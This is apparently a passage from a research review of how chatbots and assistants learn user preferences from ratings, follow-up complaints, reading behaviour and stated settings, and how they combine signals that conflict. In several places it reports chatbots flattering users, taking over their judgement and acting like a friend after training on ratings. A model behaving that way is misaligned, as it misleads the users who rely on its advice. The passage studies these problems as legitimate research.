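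A trained chatbot does not always pick up the full bias in the ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude to take over a user's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each, then selected those that scored highest on a reward function trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The selected answers were about as likely as the rest to take over the user's judgement. The reward function had not learned the preference for such answers that appeared in users' raw feedback, but selecting by its scores did not reduce the behaviour either.

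### Deliberate is not the same as considered

Designers often assume that users' ratings are considered and their behaviour is impulsive. *Recommendation and Temptation* relies on this assumption, which is reasonable for films because viewers usually finish a film before rating it.

Advice is different because the user rates it before acting on it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to send an angry message to her sister can judge how sensible the reply sounds, but not how her sister will react, and she is still enjoying being told she is right. She means her thumbs-up as a deliberate judgement, but it may be no better considered than a click. A system that assumes it is better considered has a misspecified observation model, and will treat the reply's appeal as evidence of its value.

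Some behaviour is more considered than a hasty rating. When Ben finishes a novel and starts another by the same author, he knows more about what he is choosing than when he rates a book after one page. How much a person knew and how long they had to think matter in both cases, but the labels "implicit" and "explicit" don't show either.

Stated priorities can also misreport preference, because users set them without an answer in front of them. A user filling in a settings page may be calm and thoughtful, with nobody flattering her, but she is judging only words such as "honest" and "supportive", and she may not foresee what she will want when she is upset. If she asks for honesty but later gives high ratings to flattery, her stated priority is probably closer to what she would endorse. If she asks for brevity but keeps giving high ratings to thorough explanations, she may have learned that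 she likes them.

### Asking better questions

Much of this criticism applies to the questions developers usually ask, and better questions might get better answers. The comments about length in PRISM suggest that developers could ask about concrete features. Chen and colleagues recommend testing such questions against people's later choices. Their own evidence comes from remarks participants happened to make, so it doesn't show how well everybody would answer if asked.

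Concrete questions might also reveal flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. A user who can't tell whether an answer was objective could probably say whether it mentioned how her sister might feel. The developer would then know what the answer lacked, but the user might still prefer it that way. The developer would need another reason, such as her earlier request for honest advice, to treat the omission as a fault.

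Developers could also wait before asking users whether advice helped. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues propose training on long-term outcomes and having chatbots check in with users from time to time. It isn't yet clear how well either approach would work. Fewer people are likely to answer a week later, and those who do may not remember which piece of advice helped.

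Delaying the rating should help most when people find out for themselves how the advice turned out. The student who finished her assignment at midnight could give a more useful rating after the exam in June, and the users who regretted sending messages Claude wrote would presumably say so the next day. A delay would help less with users who came to believe a conspiracy theory, most of whom still believed it at the end of the conversation. A woman whom a chatbot talked out of apologising to her sister may be just as pleased with the advice a month later, because she will never learn that her sister would have forgiven her.

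## What the behaviour of chatbot users shows

Users rarely rate chatbot answers, either immediately or later. Shops and video sites with few ratings can use purchases and viewing records instead. Chatbots have nothing quite like these records, because users don't pay for each answer and usually see only one. Developers therefore look for evidence in what users do during and after the conversation.

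### How few answers get a rating

Researchers often repeat that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up. Chang and colleagues take this figure from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites a May 2024 guide by Tuomas Lounamaa on the blog of Nebuly, a software company. The estimate therefore seems to come from a vendor's blog post, not a published study.

Logs from real products also show that users rarely rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied how 372 developers at Google used an AI coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 answers, or 0.6%, and these ratings came from 2% of their conversations. Users of an AI tool for scientific research gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 2% of its reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*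 (2026).

These are percentages of answers, conversations or reports, so they don't confirm the claim about users. The approximately 120 rated conversations at Google could have come from a handful of developers or from nearly a third of them.

The few conversations that people rate may not be typical either. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, so Sharma and colleagues had to rely on them to study how conversations with Claude changed over time.

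### What could replace a click

One answer comes from the research tool, whose reports link to scientific papers. Users clicked a link in at least 15% of one type of report, and those who did were more likely to come back than those who gave a thumbs-up. But this tool works much like a search engine. Chang and colleagues note that people seldom follow the links in ordinary chatbot answers, and that it is unclear what a click would mean. A user may open a source because the answer interests them or because they don't believe it.

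Copying an answer looks more like a purchase, since the user takes the text away to use it. Some researchers have trained models on copying as well as clicks. But a student may copy an answer she hasn't read, and a programmer may copy a faulty line to show a colleague what went wrong. Tools that suggest the next few words of code provide a clearer signal, because the programmer has to accept or reject each suggestion. Nam and colleagues point out that chat lacks this signal, because users can benefit from an answer without accepting anything.

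Clicks on a button can be hard to interpret even when its purpose is obvious. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a website where an AI system comments on research papers. Visitors could vote on each comment or click "resolve" to mark it as dealt with. They resolved 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down. Some people were apparently using the button to get rid of comments they disagreed with. A developer who counted every click on "resolve" as a success would have rewarded the system for comments that users had voted down.

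Long conversations are ambiguous too. On a video site, a long session at least suggests that something held the viewer's attention. In the Google logs, conversations in which developers sounded annoyed averaged about ten turns, compared with six when they sounded pleased and four when neutral. The annoyed developers were presumably still trying to get a working answer. But someone who talks to a chatbot for company may stay longer because she is enjoying herself.

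Ending a conversation is also an ambiguous signal, because the user may be satisfied or may have given up. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages, and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation.

### What follow-up messages reveal

Unlike a video viewer, a chatbot user can reply, and a message such as "this doesn't work" is also evidence about the last answer.

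Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each message that followed an answer. About 7% of all messages sounded negative and 1% positive, so together they were more than 13 times as common as ratings. The model's labels matched those of human readers 75% of the time. The researchers had to correct for pasted error messages, which the model tended to misclassify as the developer's displeasure. Developers who sounded more positive in the first month were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the second (correlation 0.15).

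Liu and colleagues found far more feedback, using a broader definition that includes neutral-sounding requests and rephrased questions. They read 109 conversations and labelled every message after the first. More than half of the messages late in a conversation contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

Software can miss much of this feedback. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to find feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that the human readers had marked.

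### Can a chatbot learn from complaints?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints can improve a chatbot. They used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers to old requests, then trained smaller models on those answers. In one version, GPT-4o-mini was given only the original request, and in another it was also given the user's complaint about the first answer.

The table shows the results for one small model, Vicuna-7B, using complaints from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for testing, while WildBench uses longer, more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

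| How the researchers trained the model | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Towards answers users praised and away from those they criticised | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints, written without seeing the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written after seeing the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

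Using the complaints gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. The training method could well have this effect. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, the model learns to answer the original request with a vegan recipe, though the user hadn't asked for one.

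Wang and colleagues used complaints differently and got better results on WildBench. They trained models to prefer a newly written answer to the one the user had complained about, which raised the score of a model of similar size from 48.7 to 51.7. When they instead used answers that had satisfied users as the good examples, the score fell to 37.9 after two rounds of training.

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied to Liu and colleagues in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blaming the way researchers measure improvement. They first planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a command that deletes inactive users from a database into one that deletes all users. They then asked a model to improve the answers, with varying amounts of feedback. A small model fixed the error 49% of the time with no feedback, 60% when told only that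 something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it. A thumbs-down gives a developer about as much information as saying only that something is wrong, while a typed complaint can give as much as saying how to fix it.

They repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A large model fixed 89% of the problems when it saw the complaint and 70% when it did not, while a small model fixed 53% and 26%. A third model then judged pairs of answers in which only the one written with the complaint had solved the problem. The judge could declare a tie, and it preferred the corrected answer in only 34% of the large model's pairs and 54% of the small model's. Judges also had more trouble recognising corrections that they could not have made without help. If automatic judges overlook corrections, earlier studies that relied on them may have underestimated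 how useful complaints are.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker than these numbers make it seem. The researchers used a model to judge whether each answer had solved the problem. It checked whether the answer dealt with the complaint, which clearly favoured answers written with the complaint in mind. Its judgements also agreed only weakly with those of a human annotator. The researchers expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they did not train a model on the corrected answers.

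The complaints they threw out may matter more for personalisation. They kept only those that would apply to anybody who asked the same question, which a model judged to be 48% of the total. The rest reflected personal taste or circumstances, such as wanting the pasta to be vegan. The experiment therefore shows that complaints help a chatbot correct its mistakes, but doesn't test whether they help it learn what a particular person likes.

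### Mouse and eye movements

Even users who never complain have to read the answers. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse and eye movements of crowdworkers who each chose a topic from Wikipedia and questioned two chatbots about it side by side. After each pair of answers, the worker said which one was better.

The best model using only the text correctly predicted the worker's preference about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that also used mouse and eye movements was right 64% of the time. Mouse movements contributed more than eye movements, especially for long answers, which workers had to scroll through. Workers generally spent more time on answers they liked and read further into them, much as newsgroup readers did in 1994.

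This is good evidence that reading behaviour helps predict ratings, but it can't show which to trust when the two disagree. The researchers treated the workers' ratings as correct, so whenever a worker lingered over one answer but preferred the other, they counted the prediction as a mistake. The worker may have lingered because the answer was confusing, or may have enjoyed it but given the higher rating to an answer that looked more thorough. The workers also knew they would have to compare the answers, so they may have read differently from someone who just wants to fix a tap.

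The researchers trained eight small models on preferences predicted from mouse movements and text, and then on the workers' actual ratings. An AI judge scored answers from 1 to 10, and training on the predictions improved the scores by 0.35 points, compared with 0.11 for the ratings. The researchers think the ratings did poorly because they came without a measure of confidence. The predictions had one, which let the researchers give more weight to clear cases. The comparison between behaviour and ratings would have been fairer if workers had also reported how sure they were.

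### Four chatbots compared blind

PRISM-X is more useful for studying disagreement, because it recorded what people said and did without treating either as the correct answer. The 530 people whom Kirk and colleagues invited back in September 2025, two years after the original PRISM study, came from 52 countries. Each compared four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary version of Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta
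- the same model after further training on the pooled PRISM ratings
- a model trained on those ratings that also learned a separate representation of each participant's tastes
- a Llama model whose prompt contained the participant's age, job and other details, in some cases with a summary of their past preferences

Participants held four conversations, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. They began each conversation by sending the same message to all four chatbots and choosing the best answer. They then talked to the chatbots side by side for at least two minutes, writing to each as often as they liked. Finally, they ranked the chatbots, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10.

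| Chatbot | Share of first choices after one answer | Rating compared with the ordinary model | Weekly bid compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with individual tastes | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Personal details in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the benefit came from learning what people like in general. Learning individual tastes added only about 1.5 points out of 100 to the ratings, and the extra 10 cents in the bids could have been due to chance. Participants' tastes are unlikely to have changed since 2023, because 92% agreed that the description of their preferences they wrote then still applied. The poor result for personal details was largely due to shorter answers, and it may not apply to larger models.

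Kirk and colleagues also recorded which chatbot each participant wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, how many messages they sent each chatbot and how much they typed. Ratings and bids indicated the same favourite 72.3% of the time, but these explicit measures agreed with the behavioural ones only about 30–39% of the time. With four chatbots to choose from, two unrelated measures would agree about 25% of the time, so behaviour was a poor guide to what participants said they preferred.

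On average, participants liked the chatbot that had learned their individual tastes better than the ordinary model, and they wrote more to it. They also liked the one trained on pooled ratings better than the ordinary model, but did not write more to it. They liked the one with their details in its prompt less than the ordinary model, but did not write less to it. A developer who counted messages would have noticed only the first of these three differences.

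Kirk and colleagues take the disagreement as a reason not to rely only on what users report, but it could equally be a reason not to rely on these behavioural measures. Participants were told to talk to every chatbot for long enough to form an opinion, so someone who quickly found a favourite might have spent the remaining time testing the others. People also sometimes send more messages because they are dissatisfied, as the Google logs suggest.

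The agreement between ratings and bids may also be overstated, because participants gave both in the same questionnaire and may have wanted to be consistent. Their ratings and rankings in that questionnaire still disagreed about the favourite 31% of the time. No behavioural measure could perfectly match a person's judgements if they vary this much within a few minutes.

Training on ratings also changed the chatbots in ways that participants rewarded. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The chatbots trained on ratings scored higher than the other two by 0.5 points for sycophancy, 0.6 for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) and 0.5 for giving specific answers. Their opening answers were also 71 characters longer.

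Each additional 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied the odds that participants would choose it by about 1.6. After controlling for length and the other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.9 points higher. Participants therefore rewarded flattery, but they rewarded useful detail about twice as much. Counting messages would not have revealed the flattery, because the chatbot that learned individual tastes was among the more sycophantic and also held participants' attention better than the ordinary model.

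### Preferences mentioned in passing

All these behavioural measures ignore what the conversation is about. A user who asks for help with an email to a restaurant may reveal that she loves spicy food without telling the chatbot what she likes or judging its answer. A person reading the email would probably notice this preference.

*PersonaMem-v2* tests whether chatbots notice preferences that users reveal in passing. It uses GPT-5 to create 1,000 imaginary users with over 20,000 preferences between them, most of which appear only as details in everyday tasks such as editing and translation. At the end of a long conversation history, the user asks a new question, and the chatbot chooses between four reasonable answers, only one of which suits that user.

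In December 2025, OpenAI's models got 37–48% of these questions right, when guessing would get 25%. Removing unrelated conversations from the history made no significant difference, so the models mainly struggled to interpret the clues, not to find them. A much smaller model reached 55% after being trained to keep a short, readable memory of each user and update it as the conversations went on. OpenAI has since released stronger models than those tested.

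Across all the models tested, accuracy was 49% when the user's preference fitted a stereotype about people like her, 42% when it was neutral and 33% when it went against the stereotype. In the last case, the models were partly guessing from her background instead of learning from what she wrote. They did worst, at 17.5%, on questions that required them to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's. For example, if Alice asks for help planning a birthday dinner for a friend who hates cake, a model may wrongly infer that Alice hates it.

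Real users' preferences may be harder to infer than those of these imaginary users. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues asked GPT-4o to play each participant, using that person's profile. The simulated users volunteered more about their values and experiences than the real participants did, and often repeated details from their profiles word for word. After seeing a participant's actual conversations, GPT-4o guessed their favourite chatbot correctly only 40% of the time, while the participants' own ratings identified it 69% of the time.

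PersonaMem-v2 used a newer model and filtered out about 70% of the questions it generated, so its users may be more realistic. But scoring a chatbot's inferences requires knowing the right answers, which is easy with imaginary users because each has a definite list of preferences. A real person may have no settled view until the chatbot asks.

### When a remembered preference gets in the way

A chatbot can infer a preference correctly and still misuse it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help her sleep. A chatbot that searches its memory for anything about music will find this preference and may recommend dance tracks.

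The paper tested whether models could tell when to ignore a preference, when to take it into account and when to let it determine the answer. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time, while the four models tested did so 6–38% of the time. GPT-5, the newest of them, scored 12%. The paper argues that more capable models are worse at this because they attend more closely to everything in their input, but the smallest model had the lowest score in this test. The results fit the paper's claim better when models had several irrelevant preferences to ignore at once. The smallest model then ignored all of them in 12% of cases, and GPT-5 in none. Both models are now old, so these scores may not describe current assistants.

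The proposed solution is an observation model of how people phrase requests. For each thing the user might want, the assistant estimates how likely she would be to ask for it in the words she used. Suppose she wants rhythmic music 80% of the time and calm music 20% of the time. She asks for "something to help me sleep" 1% of the time when she wants rhythmic music and 30% of the time when she wants calm music. Out of 1,000 requests for music, 8 would use these words to ask for rhythmic music and 60 would use them to ask for calm music. If she uses these words tonight, the chance that she wants rhythmic music is therefore 8 in 68, or about 12%, even though her general preference hasn't changed.

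This approach fixed nearly 80% of the bad responses the researchers had collected from a large commercial assistant. The approach works only if the estimates are realistic, and if a user has never asked the assistant for sleep music, it has to base them on what other people say.

### How users feel about being observed

Even an accurate inference may be unwelcome. At the end of PRISM-X, participants rated six methods of personalisation for usefulness, comfort and control. On a scale from 0 to 100, active methods, which rely on judgements people give on purpose, averaged 74.2, while passive methods averaged 52.5. Participants were most willing to let a chatbot use their stated preferences and ratings, and least willing to let it use their physical reactions or psychological traits. Chat history came in between, because participants found it useful but felt it gave them less control.

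Eye tracking is presumably one of the less welcome methods. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

People may react differently when they see what a system has inferred about them. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that analyses a person's ChatGPT history and displays conclusions the person never stated. For instance, it might infer from a request for help with an email about sick leave that the user feels under pressure at work. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users judged 215 such inferences about themselves and reacted with curiosity more often than distress.

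Most participants still found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted, while others were correct but participants didn't think the system needed them. Some participants wanted to correct or delete a misleading inference, while others accepted an accurate one as long as they could limit who used it. Participants were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using inferences to improve conversations, and much less comfortable with advertisers or other companies' apps using them.

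Eighteen people who agreed to have their chat histories analysed are unlikely to represent everyone, although even those who described themselves as very concerned about privacy were generally comfortable with the provider. The study also suggests that displaying inferences can help users correct them. If an assistant tells Alice that it thinks she dislikes cake, she can reply that her friend was the one who disliked it. The assistant then no longer has to rely on a guess from her emails, and Alice corrects one sentence instead of filling in a page of settings.

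## Combining signals that disagree

An assistant can't check every inference with Alice before it orders her lunch, so it often has to act on the evidence it already has. In this case, her lunch record favours cake and a remark favours toast. To combine the two, the assistant needs a common scale for how much evidence each provides.

### Every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed such a scale in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat everything a person does or says as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people tend to choose options that lead to outcomes they want.

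The choice set contains everything the person could have done. If a robot shows its owner two routes across a room and asks which is better, the choice set is those two routes. If she switches the robot off, the set is switching it off or leaving it alone.

A "grounding function" then translates each option into an outcome. A reward function can score a route across the room but not the sentence "Avoid the rug", so the robot has to work out which routes would satisfy the sentence. Switching the robot off translates into it stopping where it is, and leaving it alone translates into the route it was about to take, so the owner shows that she would rather the robot stopped by pressing the button.

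Finally, a formula describes how people choose. The probability that someone picks an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where exp(x) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. The number β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to pick the best option. Suppose Alice is choosing between cake and toast, and her reward for cake is 1 higher. She picks cake 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99.3% of the time when β is 5. Jeon and colleagues show that, for a person who settles for "good enough", this formula adds the fewest assumptions once we fix how far her choices fall short of the best on average.

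A system can use the same formula for a purchase, a thumbs-down or a spoken instruction. It can also interpret an instruction by considering what else the person could have said. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but an owner who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

The word "implicit" in the paper's title refers to the set of options a person chooses from. Jeon and colleagues call this set explicit when the person sees the options, and implicit when the researcher has to guess what they were. A web designer would call the request "answer in French" explicit, but by this definition it is a choice from an implicit set, because nobody showed the user a list of possible sentences. The paper also distinguishes information that people communicate on purpose from information they "leak", which is closer to the web designer's distinction.

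Guessing the choice set is risky. If the café has run out of toast and Alice has cake for lunch, an assistant that wrongly includes toast among her options will count her lunch as evidence that she prefers cake to toast.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this framework to compare several kinds of feedback. With only five examples of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because one demonstration shows that a person preferred it to many alternatives. With unlimited examples, comparisons ruled out the most. But even unlimited feedback from one environment wasn't enough to distinguish between some reward functions.

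### Ten lunches and one request

Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on whether Alice's reward for cake is 1 higher or 1 lower than her reward for toast. It has seen her choose cake over toast ten times and has heard her ask for toast once. Its developer assumes that people choose lunch carelessly (β = 1) but say what they want carefully (β = 5).

Alice would choose cake 73% of the time if she preferred it and 27% of the time if she preferred toast. Each lunch where she chooses cake therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers it by 73/27, or about e.

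| Evidence | Resulting odds |
|---|---|
| One cake lunch | e, or about 2.7 to 1 for cake |
| Ten cake lunches, each a separate choice | e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1 for cake |
| One request for toast | e⁵, or about 148 to 1 for toast |
| The request and ten separate choices | e⁵, or about 148 to 1 for cake |
| The request and ten lunches that count as one choice | e⁴, or about 55 to 1 for toast |

The same ten lunches and one request can therefore make the assistant almost certain of either answer. Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct if the signals are independent once we know what the person wants. The lunches would be independent in this way if Alice thought afresh each day about what to eat. But if she decided years ago to have cake at work and hasn't reconsidered, the assistant has seen the same choice ten times.

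Most habits are somewhere in between. With these values of β, the assistant should order cake if the ten lunches count as more than five separate choices and toast if they count as fewer, but it can't tell from the record how many they count as. Requests can be repetitive too. If Alice asked for toast ten times in front of the same friends, treating the requests as independent would give odds of e⁵⁰ to 1 in favour of toast.

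The values of β also affect the answer. If β were 0.4 for lunches, ten separate choices would favour cake by a factor of only e⁴, and the single request would outweigh them. To measure β, the developer needs some occasions when he already knows what Alice wants. He can't infer it from her behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

The formula treats mistakes as random, so no positive value of β describes someone who regularly gives in to temptation. The developer could add this possibility as a separate hypothesis. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that Alice wants toast but gives in, and so chooses cake as often as someone who prefers it. The ten lunches fit this hypothesis as well as they fit a real preference for cake, and the request fits it much better. Even if the lunches are separate choices, the probability that she wants toast rises from less than 1% to about 75%.

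He should also consider that Alice may want cake but ask for toast to impress her friends. If he gives this a 1% chance too, the probability that she wants cake rises to 57%. Allowing for two explanations he thought very unlikely has moved him from near-certainty to roughly even odds.

### How people choose to give feedback

Signals can also depend on each other because people choose which kind to give. Jeon and colleagues call this "meta-choice". If a robot's owner can only switch it off, she may do so because its route is slightly wrong. If she switches it off when she could have pushed it onto a better route, she probably thinks that no small correction would help.

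One test of this idea used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without crossing lava. A simulated person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. When every possible correction still led through lava, switching the robot off was the better choice, and a robot that considered that the person could have corrected it instead became more certain that lava was bad. When a correction could avoid the lava, the person's choice to correct the robot rather than switch it off showed that reaching the goal was important.

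The robot did much worse if it drew these conclusions when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random. Jeon and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring meta-choice for people who are bad at choosing how to give feedback. The same caution applies to chatbots, because someone who has never changed a setting may be happy with it or may not know it exists.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

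Multiplying probabilities can produce even stranger results when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose the café also serves pasta, and the assistant starts with no preference between the three dishes. It uses one model of how Alice speaks and another of how she eats:

| What Alice wants | Probability that she asks for toast | Probability that she keeps eating cake | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
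| Toast | 0.99 | 0.000001 | About 0.000001 |
| Cake | 0.000001 | 0.99 | About 0.000001 |
| Pasta | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The assistant would conclude with 98% confidence that Alice wants pasta, which she has neither asked for nor eaten. This happens because one model assigns far too low a probability to toast and the other to cake.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn about this problem. When an observation model is misspecified, every reward function may fit at least one source very badly, and the combined result is likely to be meaningless. More realistic models of people would help, but the researchers doubt that anyone can make them perfect. They instead take the two conflicting reward functions as given and look for a wider range of reward functions that Alice might have. They want this range to meet four requirements:

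- **Mixtures.** A source may be right about some features and wrong about others. The range should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other.
- **Compromises.** If one source cares mostly about price and the other mostly about speed, the range should include every balance between them.
- **Agreement.** If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the range should too. A household robot need not ask whether to wash dishes with soap if both sources tell it to.
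- **Balance.** The behaviours that the two sources recommend should be about equally likely, even if one source uses much larger numbers.

It is hard to meet all four, because a system that considers every mixture will sometimes doubt things on which both sources agree.

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes the behaviour that the two reward functions lead to. It picks a random proportion, such as 30%, and simulates an agent that follows the cake reward function in 30% of its attempts and the toast reward function in the rest. It then finds a single reward function that would explain all of this behaviour. MIRD repeats these steps with different proportions to build a range of possible reward functions.

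Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that an agent following any reward function in this range will, on average, serve Alice's true wants at least as well as if it had followed the worse of the two sources. The proof assumes the agent makes random errors at the same rate as MIRD's simulated agents. The guarantee is modest, since both sources could be bad.

MIRD meets the requirements for agreement and balance, but not those for mixtures and compromises. A variant called MIRD-IF also simulates agents that follow each mixture of the two sources. It meets the requirements for mixtures, compromises and balance, but only a weak version of the agreement requirement.

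The researchers tested both methods in a simulated kitchen. The agent could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but couldn't undo any step. Its planner was meant to avoid actions that would rule out something Alice might want. One source scored cake at 3 and pasta at 1, while the other scored toast at 3 and pasta at 1.

With MIRD, the agent made dough, which could still become cake or toast. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because both sources might have been wrong about their favourite dishes, in which case Alice would want pasta. Making dough is better if at least one source is right, but saving the flour is safer if both may be wrong.

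In another test, one source gave toast a score of 1, and the other gave cake a score between 0.01 and 0.7. When the researchers added the two reward functions, the agent always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the best at keeping the larger score from determining what the agent made, although the agent sometimes did nothing when it could have safely made dough.

The kitchen was tiny, and MIRD requires a model of what every action will do, so it would be hard to use for real tasks. It also doesn't account for the amount of evidence, so with equal settings for the two sources, a reward function inferred from ten lunches gets the same weight as one inferred from a thousand. This prevents the assistant from counting one habit many times, but it also removes information that could distinguish a passing habit from a lasting taste. A developer could give one source more weight, but would need a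 reason to trust it more.

### Four flights

An assistant that considers a range of possible reward functions can also tell when it needs to ask the user. Krasheninnikov and colleagues imagine that Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. The available flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take nine, five, two and one hours respectively.

Each flight's penalty in the table is its price times the weight on cost, plus its hours times the weight on time. The flight with the lowest penalty, in bold, is best for a person with those weights.

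| Weights on cost and time | $1, 9 hours | $2, 5 hours | $6, 2 hours | $9, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | **18** | 23 | 56 | 82 |
| 1 to 1 | 10 | **7** | 8 | 10 |
| 1 to 2 | 19 | 12 | **10** | 11 |
| 1 to 9 | 82 | 47 | 24 | **18** |

Alice's past bookings suggest weights of 9 to 1, and her statement suggests 1 to 9. An assistant that added these together would get equal weights and book the $2 flight without any sign of doubt. But any of the four flights could be best, depending on how much the assistant relies on each source, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that it should check with Alice before booking.

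The assistant could ask how much she would pay to arrive an hour earlier. If her answer is less than $0.25, the cheapest flight is best. The $2 flight is best between $0.25 and about $1.33, the $6 flight between about $1.33 and $3, and the fastest flight above $3. The assistant therefore needs only a rough answer. It also doesn't have to decide whether her statement or her bookings were misleading. Perhaps she was on holiday when she booked the cheap flights and now has a meeting to attend.

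### When a question is worth asking

Alice may get annoyed if the assistant asks about everything. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* suggests comparing the trouble of answering a question with how much the answer is likely to improve the assistant's decision (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose the assistant thinks the four rows of the flight table, in which an hour of Alice's time is worth about $0.11, $1, $2 and $9, are equally likely. If it has to book without asking, the $9 flight is the best choice by a few cents, with an average cost of $12.03 including the value of her time. If she first tells it what an hour is worth to her, it can choose the best flight in each case, and the average cost falls to $9.25. Asking is therefore worthwhile if reading and answering the question is less than $2.78 worth of trouble to her. If she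 can easily change the booking afterwards, the assistant may do better to book a flight and let her correct it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant called REVOIR that makes this comparison. It uses a language model to generate several things the user might want and to simulate how she would answer a question in each case. REVOIR then estimates how much the answer would improve its actions, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

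In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, where users could correct an answer, REVOIR often concluded that asking first would bring no benefit. General reasoning models did not weigh asking against answering well, and they asked for clarification less often when they reasoned for longer.

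The simulated users were language models with preferences assigned by the researchers. Real users may not know what they want, and may give the same misleading answer twice, as Alice might if her friends were listening. The assistant would learn more by asking her privately, "Should I order what you usually have, or what you said you'd like to eat?"

That question mentions the conflict and lets her explain it. Her answer also tells the assistant what to order, even if she had no settled preference until it asked.

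### Letting settings decide

An assistant could instead obey a setting whenever one applies, and make inferences only when none does. If Alice chooses "no desserts at lunch", the assistant orders toast however often she has eaten cake. She can easily predict what the assistant will do, and if she chose the setting to protect herself from temptation, the assistant will keep following it even if she later gives in.

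This policy assumes she understood the setting, still agrees with it and meant it to cover the case. But she may have chosen it during a diet two years ago and overridden it by hand every day since. Those overrides suggest the setting is out of date, so the assistant should ask her whether to change it. If it quietly started ordering cake, the setting would no longer give her any control. A default she has never changed deserves less deference, because she may not have chosen it.

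### Using what people say to interpret what they do

Settings cover few cases and most users don't rate much, but a system can use a small number of deliberate judgements to interpret a much larger amount of behaviour. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this with Twitter's notifications. Users could mark a notification "See less often", and the researchers assumed that nobody did so for a notification they valued. They call such a trusted signal an "anchor".

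A simplified example shows how an anchor works. Suppose users value half of their notifications, and reply to 10% of all notifications but only 2% of those they mark "See less often". If the marked notifications are typical of unwanted ones, users reply to 2% of unwanted notifications, so they must reply to 18% of the ones they value. When a user replies to a notification, there is therefore a 90% chance that they value it.

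The same calculation gives the wrong result for notification opens, because people often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. Suppose they open 40% of all notifications but 60% of those they mark as unwanted. The calculation would imply that they open only 20% of the ones they value, and that opening a notification is a sign of not wanting it.

Milli, Belli and Hardt encountered this problem in the real data. They compared three models that made different assumptions about how users' actions depend on one another. The table shows the probability that a user valued a notification, given that she did something with it. Without any information about her behaviour, the probability was 0.5.

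| Behaviour | All actions independent | Some actions require others | Users may also look before marking "See less often" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it in the app | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watched a video in it | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replied | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
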